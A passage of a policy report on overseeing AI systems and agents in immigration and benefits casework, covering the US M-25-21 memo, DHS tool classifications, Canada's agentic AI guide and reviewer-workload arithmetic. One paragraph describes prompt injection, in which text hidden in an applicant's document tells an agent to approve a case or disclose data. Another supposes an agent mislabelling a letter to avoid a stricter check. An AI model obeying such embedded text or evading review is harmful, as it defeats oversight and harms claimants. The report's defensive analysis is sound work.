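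Even at level 3, it is uncertain whether the officer would be making the final decision or only recording it. The directive is clearer about who must decide than about what that person must know. A claimant might do better in the Federal Court, which looks for a transparent and intelligible decision, because an officer who does not know why a claim was suspicious will find it hard to write one.

### The American "principal basis" test

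The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The memo classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action that has legal force or significantly affects people's rights or safety.

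An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train staff to interpret its output. It must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memo lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including immigration risk assessments, decisions on continued eligibility for benefits, and benefit fraud detection.

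Those requirements would cover the model used by the officer with 200 files if she worked for a federal agency. She has almost no reason to stop a payment except the flag, so the flag is a principal basis for her decision. Her review does not exempt the model, because under the memo AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The memo does not define "suitable" oversight, so it is unclear whether 2.4 minutes per file would qualify.

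The rules would not apply if the agency replaced its model with a fixed formula, because M-25-21 excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". None of these safeguards would therefore cover a federal version of Robodebt.

### The dispute over Homeland Security's tools

An agency can overcome the memo's presumption by explaining in writing why a tool does not meet the definition. In January 2026, DHS listed 51 active uses of AI as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS said the software only supported a decision.

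The best-known example is ELITE, which the technology company Palantir supplies to ICE. It uses language models to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records, and produces leads for deportation officers. The Department of Homeland Security says in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* that the output is "limited to normalized address data" and that officers check its source, review and validate it before deciding how to act, and base enforcement on the full investigation.

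In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, calls this defence a fallacy. Froude argues that people cannot review an AI system's output without being influenced by it, and that the system has already selected which information to use and which to leave out. Just Security, a law and policy website, published a similar criticism before the current memo, when DHS relied on human review to keep tools out of the "rights-impacting" class under the Biden administration's rules.

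Froude's general claim goes too far, because an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. Almost any search tool influences its user, and the screeners in Allegheny County often departed from the score they saw. Her example of surveillance towers on the border is more persuasive. DHS says the towers merely alert agents to what the AI has detected, but agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

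DHS has a reasonable case that extracting an address differs from rating a person. An officer can check the address against the warrant, but the officer with 200 files cannot check an unexplained flag this way. The check protects people only if officers make it, and a wrong address could send armed agents to the wrong home. The ELITE entry does not give the number of leads that officers correct or reject, which would be much better evidence than a statement that officers review them.

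Under the memo's sentence on human oversight, an agency cannot avoid the high-impact class merely by having a reviewer. Otherwise, the 200-file officer's agency could avoid it by writing that an officer validates every flag. But the agency itself judges whether the output is a principal basis.

DHS revised its list in July 2026, three months after the deadline for high-impact tools to meet the minimum requirements. It downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the app's safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The memo requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each such determination, so the missing explanation is hard to defend. DHS did give a reason for downgrading a database that officers use to screen visa applications with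 facial recognition, on the grounds that it is an advanced search function.

DHS did, however, move an airport security tool up into the high-impact class. It also retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated migrants outside detention from one to five for their risk of absconding. That score had been classed as high-impact, so DHS does not claim that every tool with a human user is exempt.

Outside assessments of the list differ partly because they cover different things. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Congress's audit office found in February that the list contained the required information, but did not test whether the tools were accurate. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that DHS had not met even the Trump administration's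 minimal standards of transparency. The public can still learn very little from a complete list, and the July deletions came after the auditors' finding.

The classification may matter less than it did before September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a new DHS directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the officer could grant these waivers without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

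The directive requires any waiver to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Under the M-25-21 memo, the chief AI officer must justify each waiver of the high-impact safeguards in writing, recertify it every year, report it to the White House budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. Those conditions should still bind DHS when it waives a safeguard that the memo requires. They offer less protection where a ban exists only in the department's own directive.

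## How should governments oversee AI agents that handle applications and claims?

Governments should control what an AI agent does to people before a decision as well as the decision itself, and should give reviewers evidence selected without the agent. An agent can search records, write to a claimant, contact an employer and draft a refusal, so it may have shaped everything in the file by the time an official opens it.

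### What the software does in late 2026

Governments have disclosed using language models in immigration and benefits offices mostly to read, search and summarise documents. The clearest live example is the Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews, piloted in 2024. It went into operation on 27 April 2026, according to a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). Staff must still read all the evidence before they decide a claim.

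That rule is hard to reconcile with the time the tool saves. In the pilot, staff with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than other staff, a saving of 32%, according to an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament. These figures imply that reviews took about 72 minutes without summaries and about 49 with them. Knowing the outline can help staff read a transcript faster, but the same saving could occur if some staff skipped pages. The Home Office could find out whether they do by logging which pages they open.

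In the Home Office pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. Even after they removed the faulty 9%, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received, according to Parallel Parliament. In an answer about live use, the minister mentioned regular quality checks and plans for reporting errors, but no specialist check of every summary. The Home Office may have dropped a check between pilot and rollout, as HMRC did with child benefit.

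The Home Office's second tool, which searches information about asylum seekers' home countries, was still in testing in April. In the United States, the immigration agency USCIS uses text analysis in humanitarian programmes to highlight patterns for officers, but the tool makes no decisions. That description comes from *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the federal AI inventory by Alma, a company that sells immigration services.

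Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, reported that the head of patents at the US patent office said giving examiners AI agents could shorten its review process to one year. Australia's Department of Home Affairs, in a March 2026 statement reproduced in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*, committed to human review before any AI system makes an administrative decision or takes an action that affects someone. Including actions is sensible because an agent can do harm long before anyone makes a decision, but the commitment offers little protection if the review is nominal.

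### The plan to automate DACA renewals

In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that his department would launch its first automated application system "in 30 days", according to IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026). The system would start with the backlog in Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which protects about 500,000 people from deportation and lets them work. These people came to the United States as children and must renew their permits every two years.

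It is unclear whether the system ever launched. If it did, it had not cleared the backlog by October 2026. The median renewal time was about 15 days in the 2025 financial year but rose to about 70 days between October 2025 and February 2026, according to CNN's *DACA recipients are losing protections and work permits as renewal delays surge*. CBS News' *DACA renewal applications face record delays, costing some their jobs* (2026) reported that the median had reached seven months by October 2026.

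The government attributes the delays in processing DACA applications to stricter screening. Sarah Krieger, a former USCIS official who now works for an advocacy group, gave another reason in Lake Geneva Regional News' *Processing delays create problems for DACA recipients*, saying the agency had temporarily paused an existing automated system for DACA and other applications. Both explanations could be right. If screening causes most of the delay, software that reads forms faster will do little to shorten it. But doing without automation can hurt people too, as an immigration lawyer near San Diego lost her job after her permit expired.

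Mullin also wanted a form that applicants could not submit until they had filled it in correctly. This would catch missing answers, but it could also shut out someone whose circumstances don't fit the boxes. The agency would then have no application to review or refusal to reconsider.

### What changes when an agent prepares the case

Rosa, the cleaner from the first example, lost one of her two jobs, but an out-of-date tax record still showed both. Suppose an agent prepares her case. It finds the second employer in the tax file and stops searching, so it never opens the photograph of her dismissal letter, which she uploaded under the wrong heading. It emails the employer and gets no reply. It then gives Rosa 14 days to respond through an online account that she rarely checks. When she doesn't respond, it writes a summary and drafts a refusal on the grounds that tax records show undeclared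 wages and that neither Rosa nor the employer answered.

Rosa and the employer did not answer, and the tax records do show the wages. A caseworker who compares the summary with the tax record will find that they match. To find the letter, she would have to read through the original file, which is the work the agent was supposed to save her. With an ordinary risk score, she would have had to gather the evidence herself and might have found the letter.

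The biggest difference between agents and the older triage systems is that an agent can both gather the evidence and summarise it. Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County could correct faulty scores because they had the original call and the family's records. A caseworker who relies on an agent for both tasks can lose that protection without anyone deciding to remove it. Links to the agent's sources are only a partial remedy because they lead to the documents it used, so the caseworker also needs a list of the documents it did not open.

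The agent has also affected Rosa before any formal decision. Her deadline has passed, and her former employer now knows that she is claiming benefits, but she may have nothing to appeal yet. Australia and Michigan both treated a failure to answer letters as grounds for a debt or a fraud finding, and an agent could send far more letters than either did.

An AI agent's failure to notice a document can have serious consequences even when an official makes the decision. According to *New USCIS Rule* (Pérez, 2026), since 5 August 2026 USCIS officers can deny an application without first asking for missing evidence. An officer who relied on an agent that had overlooked a document could therefore refuse the application before anyone asked the applicant about it.

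Better writing could make such mistakes harder to find. Kémy Adé could see at once that the job duties in her Canadian refusal were not hers, but Rosa's refusal would contain no invented fact for her to spot. A judge who looks mainly at the written reasons might also find them clear and well supported, even if the caseworker had read only those reasons.

### The case for using agents

Some of the older failures happened because gathering evidence was expensive. Before Robodebt, Australian officers did not investigate most of the income differences they found because of the cost. An AI agent could request payroll records in every case and calculate each person's entitlement for each fortnight, which would remove the practical argument for averaging income. An agency might still not do the work, since Human Services already had the power to demand those records and stopped using it.

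An agent could also read every file in full. Before every child benefit suspension, it could run the payroll check that HMRC thought too complicated for temporary staff. It could explain results too. Dutch parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. If the agency let it disclose the reason, an agent could tell them in their own language that the childcare contract lacked a signature.

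It would be unfair to compare an AI agent with an official who never errs, because officials make plenty of mistakes too. When the Michigan agency reviewed fraud findings that staff had helped make, it reversed almost half of them. In September 2026 DHS announced that its inspector general had found a 40% error rate in asylum decisions for Afghan evacuees, according to Newsroom America. DHS was criticising the previous administration, though, and the percentage alone does not show how many errors would have changed a decision.

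The best first job for an agent is probably to reread old refusals and look for people the agency wrongly turned down. An official would then decide whether to reopen each case. A false alarm would waste staff time, but nobody would lose a payment. By contrast, the Dutch income tax model looked only for underpayments.

A stronger argument for reducing human review applies once an agent becomes very accurate. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 proposed actions a week and one of them is wrong. If she wrongly changes just 1% of the correct ones, she will introduce about ten errors and fix at most one. She will also get little practice at spotting real mistakes. Checking every action could therefore make the results worse, and the older experiments with chatbots and benefits rules cannot rule this out.

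This argument depends on the agency knowing how accurate the agent is. How often reviewers approve the agent's decisions cannot establish that, since they may be approving its mistakes. The agency needs independent checks and an understanding of which mistakes do the most harm, because wrongly stopping one payment can do more harm than ten unnecessary reviews.

### Which earlier lessons carry over

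The lessons about bad rules apply fully to AI agents. An agent told to average people's income could write polite letters and cite every document accurately while still demanding money that nobody owed. A capable agent might point out that the instruction conflicted with the law, but Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt even after their own lawyers had told them this. The agent's warning would therefore need to reach someone outside the team that wanted the savings.

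Hiding the software's recommendation from reviewers will be harder with AI agents. The DWP can conceal a risk score from the employee who reviews a benefit advance, because the employee can judge the request on other evidence. If an agent has chosen the documents and written the summary, hiding its recommendation removes little of its influence. An agency would have to give some reviewers the original file without any of the agent's work.

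Canada allows visa software to approve applications but not to refuse them. The same rule would protect applicants from an agent that issued refusals on its own, but not from one that asked one group for more documents than another or recorded that applicants had failed to reply. Rules for agents also have to cover these steps before the decision.

### Canada's guide to agents

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives federal departments more practical advice than the other sources on agents discussed here. It uses the example of scheduling a meeting to describe four levels of autonomy. In a benefits office, a system at the first level might suggest which document to request. At the second, it would draft the request letter for approval, and at the third, it would send the letter and notify an employee. At the fourth, it would watch for replies,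 adjust deadlines within set limits and pass unusual cases to staff.

The guide favours using agents for narrow internal tasks and having public servants authorise anything consequential. It adds two principles for agents, bounded autonomy and recoverability, to Canada's existing rules on AI.

**Bounded autonomy** means limiting which data an agent can see, which tools it can use, what it can do and how fast. Agents should have read-only access by default. An agency would grant permission to send a letter or update a record only for the step that needs it.

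These limits must cover the consequences of an agent's actions. In the Australian job-seeker system, an agent permitted only to record that someone had no excuse could have triggered an automatic cancellation. The Government of Canada describes a similar hazard in an illustrative case, in which an agent meant only to draft replies starts closing clients' requests because the ticketing system links the two. The remedy in that case is to block the status change, pause the agent and alert staff.

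A weekly cap on investigations would also have spared some of the families whose child benefit HMRC investigated after it began to realise the scheme was going wrong. But a cap only gives an agency more time to notice errors, which it can do only if it measures the right things, and HMRC did not. A cap would not have corrected Robodebt's averaging rule.

**Recoverability** means that staff can pause an agent, restore what it changed and find everyone it affected. The off switch should be outside the agent's control. HMRC could restore thousands of payments automatically, which is fairly good evidence for recoverability. The Dutch childcare scandal shows its limits, because cancelling a family's debt years later could not undo the harm they had already suffered.

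Someone must also have a duty to use the off switch. Australia's employment department took almost ten months to pause its unlawful cancellations after lawyers noticed the error. The guide requires a named owner for each agent, with a delegate for absences. Agencies should also decide in advance when to stop an agent, such as after a certain number of wrongly stopped payments in a week. This recommendation is an inference from the delays, because none of these agencies tested such a trigger.

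The guide calls its third measure "resourced human checkpoints". A person should confirm any action that changes a system, such as sending a letter or updating a record, unless the action is likely to have little impact and staff can easily reverse it. The department must also plan how much review is needed, who will do it, and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue.

Requiring departments to secure experienced staff before a rollout is the measure best supported by past failures. If enforced, it should have delayed HMRC's child benefit rollout. Yet the guide sets no minimum review time per action, so a department could call a checkpoint adequately resourced even if reviewers had only two minutes for each action.

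Agencies must also keep **logs that the agent cannot alter**. These should record the tools it used, its actions, and the approvals it received. The need is clear from Canada's immigration department, where Chinook's spreadsheets were deleted daily. In Rosa's case, a reviewer could use the log to find that the agent never opened her letter, but only by comparing it with the full list of documents in her file.

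Finally, the guide recommends that human experts **occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand** and compare the results. Amsterdam's experts did something similar with the applications that its fraud model had flagged. Experts doing this should work from the original file, without the agent's summary, and be able to contact the claimant. Some should also check the rules themselves, which quality checkers in Australia's job-seeker system assumed were correct.

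Agents also bring a danger with no real precedent in the earlier cases, called prompt injection. An applicant, or someone else who supplied a document, could hide instructions in it for the agent to approve the case or disclose information. A sentence hidden in a payslip could not have changed what Robodebt's crude software did. The guide recommends treating all such text as material to analyse, never as instructions, and restricting the agent to a short list of actions.

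### Ten reviewers and 2,000 actions

Suppose a benefits agent proposes 2,000 actions a day, and ten reviewers must approve them. If each reviewer has seven hours for the work, together they have 4,200 minutes, or 2.1 minutes per action, with no allowance for breaks or phone calls.

That might be enough time to check the address on a routine letter, but not to read Rosa's file, search for missing evidence and ring her old employer. For comparison, British asylum staff took about 49 minutes to review a transcript even with an AI summary, though transcripts are much longer than most benefits documents. To spend 15 minutes on every action, the agency would need 72 reviewers.

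It could instead keep its ten reviewers and divide their time according to the harm that each action could do.

| Proposed action | Number a day | Review | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, debts and stopped payments | 120 | All, 20 minutes each | 2,400 |
| Letters with a deadline, and contact with employers or other outsiders | 380 | All, 3 minutes each | 1,140 |
| Record searches, internal notes and approvals | 1,500 | Random sample of 60, 11 minutes each | 660 |
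| **Total** | **2,000** | | **4,200** |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off. The agency accepts that it will miss some wrongful approvals so that an official can properly examine each proposed refusal. The 20 minutes must include time to look for evidence the agent missed, because only a sample of its record searches is checked.

The agency should attach a category to each permission it gives the agent, so that anything sent outside the office automatically goes to a reviewer. If the agent chose the category itself, it could mistakenly label a letter as an internal note and avoid the stricter check.

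This plan would also fail if the workload grew. If the agent began proposing 240 adverse decisions a day, reviewers would have to halve the time they spend on each one or neglect other work. The agency should hold the extra proposals until reviewers are free and, where the law allows, keep paying the people affected in the meantime. This recommendation is an inference, but HMRC's rushed expansion gives good grounds for it.

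### Utah's staged review

Reviewing every case forever may be wasteful, so an agency needs a way to reduce checks safely. The US state of Utah is trying one in medicine. In October 2026 it approved an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

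The stages protect patients most at the start, when the least is known about the system. But even if physicians found no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, an agency that stopped 10,000 payments a year could make 60 mistakes.

Utah's earlier pilot uses an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They therefore disagreed with about one in 11. Some of the disagreements may have been matters of judgement, but with a rate that high, reaching a certain number of cases would be a poor reason to relax review.

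The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the pilot succeeds. Utah has begun an independent review. It also had to answer a letter of concern signed by 11 of the 14 members of its medical licensing board (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). A benefits agency would face the same conflict of interest if the team responsible for savings judged whether the agent was ready for less review.

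Accounts of the Doctronic stages differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a check of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class is safer because an AI could do well on common blood pressure drugs before it had handled many renewals in a rarer class. A benefits agency could likewise count claims from carers, self-employed people and seasonal workers separately.

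Benefits agencies should copy the stages only for actions that help people or that staff can easily reverse. An acne patient who dislikes the AI's advice can see a doctor, but Rosa has no other government to claim from. If her agency moved refusals to the second stage, an official might discover the mistake after she had already missed her rent. Refusals, debts and stopped payments should stay in the first stage, at least until there is much better evidence. Any change to the model, its data or its permissions should restart the count.

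### What a random sample misses

In the example with ten reviewers, 60 sampled actions a day add up to 300 of the 7,500 actions in a five-day week. If 1% of all actions are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%.

Errors are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose seasonal workers make up 2% of cases, and the agent misreads the wage records of one in five of them. The overall error rate is then 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4%, or about 30 errors a week, and the chance that the sample contains at least one falls to 1 − 0.996³⁰⁰, or 70%. In three weeks out of ten, the sample would contain none of them.

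Finding one error may not be enough, because a single misread wage record looks like an accident, and the chance that the sample contains two or more is only 34%. Reviewers may also miss errors they see. If they recognise just 30% of them, the chance of catching at least one falls from 70% to 30%.

The agency could do much better by reserving part of the sample for small groups. If it took 50 of its 300 cases from seasonal workers, it could expect to find about ten errors and would almost certainly find several. The other 250 cases would still have a 92% chance of including at least one error if 1% of cases were wrong.

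Knowing which groups to choose is difficult. Complaints, appeals and the agent's known weaknesses can suggest some. Open Rights Group warns, for example, that summaries of asylum interviews are more likely to misrepresent people whose first language is not English. Reviewers should also keep an ordinary random sample, since some errors will affect a group that nobody thought of.

Once a reviewer finds one error, the rest may be easier to find if an agent made them, because one version of an agent may repeat the same mistake in every similar file, while caseworkers can each misread a payslip differently. With good logs, the agency can search for all the cases in which the agent read that kind of payslip and correct them together. Until someone detects the mistake, however, it can affect everyone who submits that kind of payslip.

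### How much of this rests on evidence

The evidence for these proposals comes from older software, chatbots and, in Utah, medicine. None of it comes from a trial of an agent that acts on immigration or benefits files.

| Proposal | Basis | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Give reviewers the original records and time to use them | Evidence from Allegheny County and HMRC, though neither used agents | Leave key documents out of some summaries and count how often reviewers find them |
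| Require approval for letters with deadlines | Evidence that unanswered letters caused false debts and fraud findings; inference that approval would prevent this | Compare wrong outcomes with and without approval |
| Hold back an agent when reviewers are busy | Inference from rushed rollouts | Compare reviewers' accuracy at different workloads |
| Keep logs that the agent cannot change | Evidence that missing records obstruct scrutiny | Ask an outside auditor to reconstruct a sample of cases |
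| Have experts repeat cases by hand | Evidence from Amsterdam | Count the errors that only the experts find |
| Reduce review in stages | Inference; the Utah pilots have not yet shown that it is safe | Keep full review for a random share of cases at every stage |
| Take extra samples from small groups | Arithmetic; the choice of groups is a judgement | Check whether later complaints come from groups that the agency left out |

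An agency could run the first of these tests before its agent handled live claims. Using closed files with known outcomes, it would give some reviewers the original documents, some the agent's summary, and others both. If reviewers with both did no better than those with only the summary, they were probably not using the documents, and guaranteeing staff access to the original file would protect very few people.
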